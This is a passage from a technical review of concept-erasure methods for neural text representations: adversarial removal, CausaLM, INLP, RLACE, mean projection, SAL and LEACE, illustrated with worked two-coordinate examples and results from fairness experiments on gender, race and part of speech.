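Removal was harder when the property was associated with the main task. Elazar and Goldberg built a version of the sentiment data in which the two racial groups had different shares of positive tweets. Without an adversary, the attacker scored 73.5%. One adversary reduced this to 60.6% and five reduced it to 58.6%, but with five, sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. The attacker could recover more of the property with every larger adversary than with the standard one.

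### Does the leak matter outside the data set?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They suspected that the attackers had learned patterns peculiar to one collection of tweets, so they tested attackers trained on the original tweets on other text. When the model had been adversarially trained, the attackers scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age on tweets by authors who were not in the training data. For gender, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 52.6% on two other sets of tweets and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. For age, it was about 50% on the reviews and social media posts, but 55.1% on the blogs.

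However, attackers also scored close to 50% on those other collections when the encoder had been trained *without* an adversary, so there was hardly any transferable gender or age information to remove. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leaks would not bias the model's decisions on new texts.

That conclusion may be too strong. An attacker trained on tweets fails on hotel reviews when the cues it learned don't work there, but a new attacker trained on the vectors of hotel reviews might find other cues. Barrett and colleagues also didn't retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had succeeded on unseen tweets. The results of Barrett and colleagues are still a good reason to test attackers on new authors and, where possible, new kinds of text. A random split of one collection can put the same author's tweets in both the training and test sets.

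### CausaLM: removing one property while keeping another

Elazar and Goldberg's training protected only what the main task needed, which is not enough for explaining a classifier's behaviour. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentiment classifier for political news, whose predictions may depend on an article's adjectives or on the politician it is about. If writers describe one politician mostly with harsh adjectives, removing information about adjectives may also remove information about who the article is about, and the change in the predictions could come from either loss.

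CausaLM therefore names a property to keep as well as a property to remove. It starts with a pretrained BERT and continues the pretraining with two extra classifiers attached. The loss for the encoder is

$$L = L_{\text{mask}} + L_{\text{next}} + L_{\text{keep}} - \lambda L_{\text{target}}$$

The first two terms are the losses for BERT's original training tasks, predicting masked words and judging whether one sentence followed another in the source text. They are meant to preserve the model's general knowledge of language. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the loss of a classifier for the kept property, and the encoder learns to reduce it. $L_{\text{target}}$ is the adversary's loss, and gradient reversal supplies the minus sign. Each classifier minimises its own loss.

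Feder and colleagues train a classifier for the main task on top of the new encoder only after this stage. The adversary therefore never competes directly with the main-task loss, unlike in Elazar and Goldberg's set-up.

In the adjectives experiment, the procedure masks every adjective and an equal number of other words. In the sentence "It's a lovely table", it might mask "lovely" and "table". The adversary takes the vector at each masked position and predicts whether the missing word was an adjective. Random guessing would be right half the time. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the vectors at the two positions hard for the adversary to tell apart.

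The encoder should keep the part of speech of every word that isn't an adjective. A second classifier labels "It", "a" and "table" with their parts of speech, and the encoder learns to make those labels easy to predict. Feder and colleagues leave adjectives out of this classifier's loss. Otherwise the classifier could learn to recognise adjectives as the words without a label, and the encoder would be trained both to hide and to reveal which words are adjectives.

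Removing information about adjectives inevitably conflicts somewhat with predicting masked words, because the hidden word "lovely" is much easier to predict for a model that can tell an adjective belongs there. Yet in the adjectives and topics experiments, the masked-word loss was lower than when BERT had the same extra training without an adversary, and in the gender experiment it was only slightly higher. Feder and colleagues read this as a sign that the language model was still intact. It could also mean that some information about adjectives remained in a form that the adversary could not use.

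### Measuring the effect on a classifier

To estimate how much a property affects a classifier, Feder and colleagues compare two classifiers for the same main task, one on top of the original BERT and one on top of the retrained BERT. They call their measure the *textual representation-based average treatment effect*, or TReATE. For $N$ test texts, let $p_c(x_i)$ be the probability that the original classifier gives to class $c$ for text $x_i$, and $\tilde{p}_c(x_i)$ the probability from the classifier on the retrained encoder. The estimate is

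$$\text{TReATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c}\left|\,p_c(x_i) - \tilde{p}_c(x_i)\,\right|$$

Suppose the original classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one text, and the other classifier gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. For a second text, the original gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the differences add up to 0.2. The average over the two texts is 0.4. This average can range from 0 to 2, and it reaches 2 when the classifiers are certain of different classes for every text.

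Because the estimate uses absolute values, changes in opposite directions cannot cancel, and anything that makes the two classifiers disagree raises it. Two classifiers trained on different encoders will disagree a little even if the property has no effect. Feder and colleagues define a check for this, which replaces the retrained BERT with one given the same extra training without the adversary, but they omit it from their tables comparing estimates with ground truth.

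### The experiments

Feder and colleagues ran four experiments. Two used product and movie reviews, with sentiment as the main task and either adjectives or topics as the target property. The other two used 33,738 sentences built from templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". The main task was to identify the mood, and the target property was the gender or race that the person's name suggested. When the target was gender, the property to keep was race, and vice versa.

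Each experiment had three versions. In the *balanced* version, the property and the label were almost unrelated. For the *gentle* and *aggressive* versions, Feder and colleagues selected the data to create a weaker and a stronger association. In the adjective experiment, they deleted the negative reviews with the highest share of adjectives from both versions, and also deleted the positive reviews with the lowest share from the aggressive version. The correlations between property and label in the three versions were 0.056, 0.4 and 0.76 for adjectives, and 0.001, 0.074 and 0.245 for gender. The correlations for race were about the same as for gender.

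For three of the properties, Feder and colleagues could calculate a ground truth by changing the text. They deleted the adjectives from each review, or replaced "Sara" and "she" with "Dan" and "he", and recorded how much the original classifier's probabilities changed. They compared CausaLM with a simple baseline, which subtracts the classifier's average output for texts without the property from its average for texts with it. For gender and race they also tried INLP, the repeated projection from *Null It Out*.

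| Property | Version | Ground truth | CausaLM | Group comparison | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
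| | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were all within 0.04 of the ground truth, and no other method came close. They also showed the large jump in the effect of race in the aggressive version. An error of this size matters more when the effect is small, and in the balanced race data the estimate was over three times the true value. The estimates were too high in five of the six gender and race comparisons, as one would expect if ordinary disagreement between two classifiers adds to the total.

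The close match for gender and race is a little puzzling, because the ground truth replaces one value with another while CausaLM removes the property, a difference Feder and colleagues acknowledge. If a classifier without gender information gave an answer halfway between its answers for Sara and Dan, the removal estimate would be only half the ground truth. The agreement therefore may not hold for other data.

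INLP overestimated the effect, by a factor of more than 40 in the balanced race data. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP also destroyed information about other properties, since it has no term to protect them. That's plausible, but the classifiers also differed. The INLP estimates came from a logistic regression that used only the vector of BERT's special first token, whereas the other classifiers also used the vectors of the individual words. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

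Nobody can delete a topic from a review and leave the rest intact, so the topic experiment had no ground truth. Feder and colleagues let an algorithm sort the vocabulary into 50 topics, chose the one most typical of movie reviews as the target, and kept the second most typical. They then checked whether removing a topic had the largest effect on the kind of reviews it was typical of. In the aggressive version, the estimated effect was 0.605 on movie reviews and 0.492 on DVD reviews, but only about 0.27 on reviews of electronics and kitchen appliances. A topic typical of book reviews showed the same pattern, with an effect of 0.656 on books and 0.137 on kitchen appliances.

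### Did the encoder lose the right information?

Feder and colleagues tested the retrained encoders by training new classifiers on them, a test that the adversaries in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments had failed. The new classifiers predicted gender and adjectives only slightly better than chance, although classifiers had predicted some of the target properties almost perfectly before retraining. Retraining removed race and topics less completely. Classifiers could still predict the properties that were meant to be kept, with accuracy 2 to 10 points lower than on the original BERT.

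These results don't show how much the kept-property term contributed. Feder and colleagues report training curves without it, but not estimates. In the adjectives experiment, adding the term made the adversary's loss peak higher and earlier and settle later, while the masked-word loss hardly changed. They also tried keeping a second topic in the movies experiment, which lowered the estimate from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced version and from 0.260 to 0.247 in the gentle one, but left it about the same in the aggressive one (0.605 and 0.607). So a little of the effect attributed to the movie topic in the first two versions may have come from the second topic.

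The retrained encoders also made classifiers more robust. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the aggressive data, where the property was a useful shortcut, and tested them on the balanced data, where it no longer helped. Replacing the original BERT with the retrained encoders raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.3% for adjectives, from 58.4% to 74.2% for topics, and from about 92% to 97% for both gender and race.

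Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a harder test for methods of this kind. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one thing changed, such as the quality of the food or the service, which gave 15,089 texts including the originals. A method had to predict how much a classifier's output would change between a review and its rewritten version. They tested several methods, including CausaLM and INLP, and most could not beat a simple baseline. One simple approach in the comparison uses the classifier's output for another real review with the desired combination of ratings. Template sentences in which little more than a name changes are much easier, so CausaLM's accuracy on gender and race is weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary text.

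### Practical choices

No single value of the weight $\lambda$ works everywhere. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments the best value was 1 for race, 1.5 for gender and 5 for age, though the value for age lowered main-task accuracy by almost six points. Feder and colleagues used 1 throughout and did not tune it. A reasonable approach is to try a target value near 1, increase $\lambda$ gradually from zero to that target during training, as Ganin and colleagues did, and watch the main-task loss for signs of instability.

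**When to stop** is harder to decide, because the adversary's accuracy can reach chance long before the property is gone. In CausaLM, the adversary's loss usually settled after one or two passes through the data, and Feder and colleagues always trained for five. It is more reliable to save the encoder at intervals and train a new attacker on each copy. The copy with the lowest attacker accuracy should then be tested with another attacker on other data, since the lowest of several scores is partly luck.

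The adversary's hypothesis class should be at least as expressive as the main classifier's. Ganin and colleagues need this condition for their theoretical guarantee. It also makes sense for fairness, because a main classifier more powerful than the adversary could exploit information the adversary misses.

To decide which properties to keep, Feder and colleagues advise drawing a causal diagram of the properties that shape a text and keeping those that are associated with the target but not caused by it. Suppose a doctor's notes contain a treatment recommendation that depends on whether the patient is depressed. The model cannot keep the recommendation and lose all information about depression, because the recommendation reveals the diagnosis. If the recommendation is left unprotected, the estimate includes the effect of depression through the recommendation as well as its direct effect. If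 the target is associated with the main task, training against even an ideal adversary can favour an encoder that discards the wrong information.

### Larger models

Merlin and Toneva applied gradient reversal to BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model in their brain-alignment experiments, which included a shuffled control. A similar control would make a CausaLM estimate easier to interpret. It could be, for example, a BERT that went through the same adversarial training with randomly shuffled gender labels.

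Retraining takes more computation as the model and the number of properties grow. Feder and colleagues updated all 12 layers of BERT, about 110 million weights, and had to repeat this for every target property and every version of the data. Comparing twenty properties in a model with billions of weights would require twenty retrained copies.

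## Projecting out directions found by trained classifiers

Gradient reversal is hard to check because the encoder and the adversary both change at every step. It is simpler to freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its saved vectors and project out the direction the classifier uses. One projection rarely removes a property completely, so a method has to choose which directions to remove and when to stop. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains one classifier after another and removes the direction each one finds. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) fixes the number of directions in advance and searches for those whose removal most reduces classifiers' accuracy.

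### Iterative nullspace projection

The *null space* of a linear classifier is the set of vectors that its weights turn into a score of zero. Projecting every representation onto the null space therefore makes that classifier useless. *Null It Out* turns this into a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine (SVM) or a logistic regression, to predict the property from the current vectors.
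2. Project all the vectors onto its null space.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. If it still does better than always guessing the most common label, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

For a two-valued property, each classifier has one weight vector $w_i$. After $m$ rounds the whole edit is a single matrix:

$$P = I - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{w_i w_i^\top}{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying a new representation by $P$ removes all $m$ directions at once.

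The formula can add up the separate projections because the weight vectors are at right angles. *Null It Out* proves this for classifiers that start with zero weights and learn by gradient descent on a convex loss. Each update adds a multiple of some training vector to the weights. After the first projection, no training vector has a component along $w_1$, so the new weights can't have one either. Each round therefore removes a new direction. A classifier for a property with $k$ values has $k$ weight vectors, so a round can remove up to $k$ directions.

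### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the representation of a noun has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. Let $c$ be $+1$ for plural nouns and $-1$ for singular ones, which are equally common, and let $s$ and $t$ be independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$x = c + s, \qquad y = s + t$$

The second coordinate tells us nothing about grammatical number by itself, but it shares the noise $s$ with the first. The class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The covariance within each class, and the covariance of all the nouns together, are

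$$\Sigma_{\text{within}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{total}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A classifier that used only $x$ would be right 84% of the time. The best linear classifier has weights $(2, -1)$, because subtracting $y$ cancels some of the noise in $x$:

$$2x - y = 2c + s - t$$

This score averages $2$ for plural nouns and $-2$ for singular ones, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ within each group. Its sign is right 92% of the time.

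INLP now removes the direction $(2, -1)$. For the plural mean, $(1,0) \cdot (2,-1) = 2$ and the squared length of the weights is 5, so the projection subtracts $\tfrac{2}{5}(2,-1) = (0.8, -0.4)$ and leaves $(0.2, 0.4)$. The singular mean moves to $(-0.2, -0.4)$. The means are closer together but still apart. All the nouns now lie on the line through $(1, 2)$, and a new classifier can use their position along it:

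$$x + 2y = c + 3s + 2t$$

The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{13}$, about 3.6, so the new classifier is right only 61% of the time. That is still better than chance, so INLP removes the direction $(1, 2)$ as well. Every noun is then at $(0, 0)$, and the representations no longer contain information about any property.

Removing the single direction $(1, 0)$ would have been enough. Only $y$ would remain, and it has the same distribution for singular and plural nouns, so no classifier of any kind could use it to predict number. INLP selected $(2, -1)$ because that direction best predicts the property, but the most predictive direction is not necessarily the best one to remove.

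### INLP on word vectors and biographies

The main experiments in *Null It Out* removed gender. One used GloVe vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. It labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" on the line between the vectors for "he" and "she" as male-biased, and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-biased. Another 7,500 words were neutral. A linear SVM separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly before the edit and scored 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still scored 85.0%, as expected, because the method is linear.

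Learning the directions from data worked much better than picking them by hand. A linear classifier scored 54.4% after 10 rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after the removal of 10 hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man".

The edit also seemed to improve the vectors. The correlation between their similarity scores and human judgements on SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs, rose from 0.373 to 0.489. *Null It Out* suggests that the vectors had contained a lot of gender information that people ignore when judging similarity. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested this by stopping INLP after 8 rounds and then removing 27 random directions instead. The correlation still rose to 0.486 on average, so the improvement came from removing dimensions and had little to do with gender.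 The later rounds also changed the vectors in unintended ways. For 40 random words, 35 rounds of INLP replaced 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours, while a single projection along the difference between the class means replaced 8.

For the biographies, where the main task is to predict a person's profession, *Null It Out* trained 300 SVMs on BERT vectors. Each SVM learned to predict gender within one randomly chosen profession, to help remove gender differences within professions that removal based on the pooled data can miss. With a profession classifier refitted to the edited vectors, the gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

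### Why INLP removes so many directions

The two-coordinate example shows one reason. Real representations have hundreds of coordinates with correlated noise, and each classifier's direction mixes the property with whatever helps cancel that noise. Removing that direction takes away only part of the difference between the classes, and the next classifier finds some of the rest.

An SVM puts its boundary where the gap between the classes is widest, so its weights depend mainly on the few points nearest the boundary. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that most points then have no influence on the projection, and the bulk of the two classes can remain well separated after it.

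Removing a property with many values takes more projections. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied 779 projections to BERT's vectors to remove the grammatical relation between words, which has 41 values, and 240 to remove coarse part of speech, which has 12. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so some of the 779 projections must have removed nothing new.

The number of rounds INLP runs also depends on its stopping rule. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of sensitive information in exported language-model vectors, set INLP to stop once a classifier for a five-valued property came within 0.3 percentage points of chance. The classifier never did, so INLP used up its limit of 20 rounds and 100 dimensions. A rule this strict can fail through sampling noise alone. On 1,000 test examples, the accuracy of a classifier that guesses at random typically differs from the expected 20% by more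 than a percentage point. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation, stopped INLP when accuracy fell below 10%, which never took more than three rounds.

Too many rounds of INLP can destroy distinctions much broader than the target. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest set of directions that encodes a distinction and compared their method with INLP. When they used INLP to remove the differences between types of verb from BERT's vectors, BERT also lost its ability to tell verbs from other parts of speech.

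### RLACE: searching for the best projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, start from the result they want. They fix the number of directions $k$ and look for the projection that leaves the best possible classifier with the highest loss. With $h_i$ for the representations, $z_i$ for their labels and $\ell$ for the loss, the problem is

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k} \; \min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\left(z_i,\; w^\top P h_i\right)$$

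where $\mathcal{P}_k$ contains every projection that removes $k$ directions. In the two-coordinate example with $k = 1$, removing $(2, -1)$ leaves a classifier that scores 61%, and removing $(1, 0)$ leaves one that scores 50%. RLACE should therefore choose $(1, 0)$.

If the classifier is a linear regression, this problem has an exact solution. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that one direction is enough, namely the covariance between the representation and the label, which is $(1, 0)$ in the example. INLP would instead remove the weights of the best regression, which multiply that covariance by the inverse of the total covariance matrix:

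$$\Sigma_{\text{total}}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the direction $(2, -1)$ again. INLP does find the best directions for some other objectives, including partial least squares, which maximizes covariance with the label.

Logistic regression has no such formula, so Ravfogel and colleagues search by gradient descent. Projections are awkward to search over because they either keep a direction whole or delete it, and the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore *relaxes* the problem by also allowing matrices that only shrink a direction, for example by half. In technical terms, the matrix's eigenvalues can take any value between 0 and 1 as long as their sum stays fixed. The set of such matrices is called the Fantope. The search alternates between three operations:

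1. Adjust the classifier's weights to lower its loss.
2. Adjust $P$ to raise the loss.
3. Replace $P$ with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

At the end, RLACE rounds the eigenvalues so that $P$ is a true projection again. In a test with $k = 6$ they were already close to 0 or 1.

Like gradient reversal, this search optimises two components against each other, here $P$ and a classifier, and Ravfogel and colleagues report that the loss did not settle smoothly. The usual guarantees for convex–concave problems don't apply, although they describe the relaxed problem as one. With the classifier's weights fixed, the logistic loss is convex in $P$, and the search tries to maximise it. Their remedy, which gradient reversal also needs, was to freeze $P$ every 1,000 batches in the GloVe experiment and train a classifier to convergence on the projected vectors. They kept the $P$ that gave this classifier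 the highest loss.

### One direction against a hundred

On GloVe vectors, removing one direction with RLACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 directions. Nonlinear classifiers still scored above 90% after RLACE.

The biographies experiment also measured the cost to the main task. Ravfogel and colleagues compressed BERT's vectors to 300 dimensions, removed gender and refitted the profession classifier:

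| | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. RLACE reduced gender prediction to that level by removing one direction and lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points, whereas INLP had to remove about 100 directions and lowered it by 7.2 points. Both methods narrowed the gap by a similar amount, but much of it remained because neither made gender unpredictable within each profession.

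How much INLP lowered accuracy depended on the encoder. When Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions before applying INLP, removing 100 directions lowered accuracy only from 85.12% to 84.98%. Fine-tuning had probably concentrated information about professions in a few strong directions that INLP mostly left intact.

They also fine-tuned BERT with gradient reversal, once against a linear adversary and once against a small neural network. By the end of training, both adversaries predicted gender with less than 55% accuracy. New classifiers trained on the resulting representations scored over 99%, a far larger leak than Elazar and Goldberg had found in their experiments on tweets.

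Ravfogel and colleagues applied RLACE to the raw pixels of face photographs to remove the property "wears glasses". Removing one direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within a percentage point of the majority rate. The edited faces all seemed to be wearing faint sunglasses. The projection had made the property uninformative by giving every face roughly the same value for it, not by removing the glasses.

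### What the number of directions means

*Null It Out* concluded from the many rounds INLP needed that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. The RLACE results contradict this. Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of both papers, has since written that the finding was a surprise, because the work on RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. Ravfogel adds that INLP needs many dimensions even on the data used to fit it, so the high count isn't just a failure to generalise to new examples.

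The number of rounds INLP needs varies even between studies of almost the same vectors. Haghighatkhah and colleagues brought a two-way gender classifier on GloVe down to 50.5% accuracy with 14 rounds, while 20 rounds were not enough in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of INLP rounds can't measure how many dimensions a property has, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. If we describe each noun above by $2x - y$ and $y$ instead of $x$ and $y$, we lose no information, since half the sum of the new coordinates is $x$. The new coordinates are $2c + s - t$ and $s + t$, and their noise is uncorrelated, so the best classifier uses only the first. Once INLP has removed that coordinate, the second contains no information about number. INLP therefore stops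 after one round instead of two, although the nouns and their labels are the same.

Jin and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations with a similar two-coordinate property. When the coordinates were unmixed, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 large-sample runs. With each of five ways of mixing them, it took at least two rounds in every run. These results don't invalidate the edit, since a new linear classifier that fails after INLP still can't read the property. But the number of rounds depends on the procedure as well as the model.

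### When to use INLP or RLACE

INLP and RLACE are no longer the natural first choice for ordinary linear removal, because researchers can now use a formula to compute a suitable edit from the class averages. In *LEACE*'s comparison, the formula was about a hundred times faster than RLACE and the only method to reach chance accuracy with a small edit, though RLACE came close. Many researchers have not switched. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning LEACE or projection along class means.

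RLACE is still useful when an edit may remove only a limited number of directions. Full linear removal of a property with 40 values can require removing 39 directions. If only five may be removed, RLACE can search for the five whose removal hurts classifiers most. It also works with any convex classification loss. However, its search requires repeated checks with newly trained classifiers.

INLP is a reasonable choice when the aim is to collect many directions that carry a property, rather than to make the smallest edit. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, use it to control how strongly a language model follows an instruction such as "use emoji". They run INLP on vectors from prompts with and without the instruction, and split each activation into the part that INLP would remove and the part it would keep. Multiplying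 the first part by a number $\beta$ and adding the two together again weakens or strengthens the trait:

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{kept}} + \beta\, h_{\text{removed}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ is ordinary removal, and $\beta = 1$ changes nothing. In Llama 3 8B, the method weakened five of the six traits by a statistically significant amount, but only three changed significantly in both directions. Refusal barely changed. For emoji use, the changes were −54% and +71%, compared with −17% and +30% for the usual method of adding or subtracting a single vector.

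INLP also lets the user trade accuracy for fairness by choosing when to stop. In a *Null It Out* experiment on tweets in which race and sentiment were strongly associated, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap between the racial groups and hardly affected sentiment accuracy. Further rounds lowered the gap and the accuracy more sharply. Training each classifier within a single profession, as in the biographies experiment, also helps fairness but doesn't require hundreds of rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed one mean difference for each of the 28 professions from BERT's vectors. Profession accuracy was 75.2%, against 74.7% with INLP, though INLP left a smaller gap (0.065 against 0.083).

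Anyone who uses INLP should record accuracy on the target property and on the main task after every round. A comparison with random directions should remove as many of them as the method itself removes. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), for example, compares 20 rounds of INLP with removing 20 random directions, and LEACE with removing one.

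## Removing a property in closed form from class averages

INLP and RLACE both train classifiers to find the directions to remove. Linear removal doesn't require this training, because the average vector of each class determines whether a linear classifier can predict the property. *LEACE* proves this and uses it to derive the smallest edit that makes a property linearly unpredictable. The theorem also justifies two simpler methods, mean projection and spectral attribute removal (SAL), which predate Belrose and colleagues' proof.

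### The equal-means theorem

A class is the set of all examples with the same value of the property, such as all plural nouns. Three conditions are equivalent:

1. No linear classifier predicts the property with a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss.
2. Every class has the same average vector.
3. Every coordinate of the vector has zero covariance with the label.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of any two scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those two scores. The usual training losses for linear classifiers are convex.

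To see why condition 2 implies condition 1, take any linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$. Suppose it gives two plural nouns scores of −2 and 2, where a higher score means more confidence in "plural". Their logarithmic losses (in natural logarithms) are 2.13 and 0.13, an average of 1.13. If both nouns had the average score of 0, each would have a loss of only 0.69. Jensen's inequality generalises this: under a convex loss, replacing scores with their average never raises the average loss. Because the classifier is linear, the average score of a class is the score of its average vector $\mu_z$. With $p_z$ for the share of examples in class $z$ and $\ell$ for the loss,

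$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot X + b,\, Z)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_z p_z\, \ell(w \cdot \mu_z + b,\, z)$$

If every $\mu_z$ equals the overall average $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss from giving every example the same score, $w \cdot \mu + b$. So for any linear classifier there is a constant guess that does at least as well.

For the other direction, suppose that a constant guess is the best a linear classifier can do under the logarithmic loss. Let $Z$ be 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, and let $p$ be the share of plurals. The best constant guess gives every noun a probability of $p$, and a logistic regression makes this guess when all its weights are zero. The gradient of the loss must be zero at that point, or a small change in the weights would lower the loss. For logistic regression, the gradient is the average of the prediction error times the vector:

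$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - Z)\,X\big] = -\operatorname{Cov}(X, Z) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

This is zero only if the plural average $\mu_1$ equals the singular average $\mu_0$. The same line shows that the averages are equal exactly when the covariance is zero. If the property has more than two values, the same argument applies to each value in turn.

The nouns in the previous section had coordinates $x = c + s$ and $y = s + t$, where $c$ is $+1$ for plurals and $-1$ for singulars. The plurals average $(1, 0)$ and the singulars average $(-1, 0)$, so the gradient of a classifier's loss at zero weights is $(-0.5, 0)$. The classifier can therefore lower its loss by giving $x$ a positive weight.

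The theorem also matters for fairness, because if women and men have the same average vector, every linear score computed from the vectors, including a score for a main task, has the same average for both groups. But classes with the same average may still differ in how widely their vectors spread. Nonlinear classifiers can detect this difference, and *MANCE* (2026) tries to remove it with a further projection.

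### Mean projection and SAL

Suppose an edit multiplies each representation $h$ by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant vector $b$. Adding a constant doesn't affect covariance, so after the edit the covariance with the label is $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$. Here $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the *cross-covariance matrix*, which has a row for each coordinate and a column for each value of the property. The column for value $z$ is $p_z(\mu_z - \mu)$, the difference between that class's average and the overall average, scaled by how common the class is. The edit guards the property against linear classifiers exactly when

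$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$$

In other words, $P$ has to turn every difference between class averages into zero.

The most direct method, *mean projection*, computes $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ for a two-valued property and projects out that direction. In the example, the direction is $(2, 0)$, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(0, y)$. Ravfogel and colleagues also derived $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ as the best direction to remove when the classifier is a linear regression.

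Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced mean projection as an alternative to INLP and tested it on the same GloVe word vectors. Mean projection left the correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and human judgements unchanged at 0.373, whereas INLP had raised it by removing extra dimensions.

Removing a property with $k$ values requires projecting out up to $k - 1$ directions. For example, if words are male-biased, female-biased or neutral, the differences "neutral minus female" and "neutral minus male" are enough, because the remaining difference is a combination of the two. These directions are usually not perpendicular, so projecting out one and then the other can leave part of one difference behind. Recomputing the class averages after each projection avoids this, as does converting the differences into perpendicular directions first.

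Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, instead apply a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix. This finds perpendicular directions in the representation and sorts them by how strongly they covary with the labels. Their method, SAL, then projects out the first few. If it removes every direction with nonzero covariance, the theorem guarantees that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. A two-valued property has only one such direction, and SAL is then the same as mean projection.

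With more values, SAL can stop early. Shao and colleagues suggest removing directions until the next one's covariance with the labels is much smaller than the first's, by a factor the user chooses. This preserves more of the representation but leaves the class averages somewhat different, so the guarantee no longer holds.

When Shao and colleagues removed gender from GloVe vectors, removing the first direction had no effect on a linear classifier's accuracy, and removing the second reduced it from 100% to 50.2%. It is surprising that a property with two values needed a second direction. One possible explanation is that the vectors were not centred. SAL's formula multiplies vectors by labels without subtracting their averages, because it assumes that the averages are already zero. If they aren't, the strongest direction may point towards the average of all the word vectors. It is therefore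 safer to centre the vectors before using SAL.

### LEACE: the smallest sufficient edit

Mean projection and SAL are orthogonal projections, like INLP and RLACE. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) drops this restriction and finds the edit with the smallest mean squared change among all those with $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$.

In the two-coordinate example, each new coordinate must be a combination of $x$ and $y$ that has zero covariance with number. Since $x$ covaries with number and $y$ doesn't, only multiples of $y$ qualify. The second coordinate can stay $y$. The first should be the multiple of $y$ that comes closest to $x$ on average, which is the prediction from a linear regression of $x$ on $y$. The covariance of $x$ and $y$ is 1 and the variance of $y$ is 2, so the regression predicts $y/2$. LEACE therefore sends $(x, y)$ to $(y/2, y)$.

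Under LEACE, the mean squared change is the part of $x$ that the regression can't predict, $2 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$. Mean projection replaces $x$ with zero, so its mean squared change is 2. A noun at $(3, 2)$ moves to $(1, 2)$ under LEACE and to $(0, 2)$ under mean projection.

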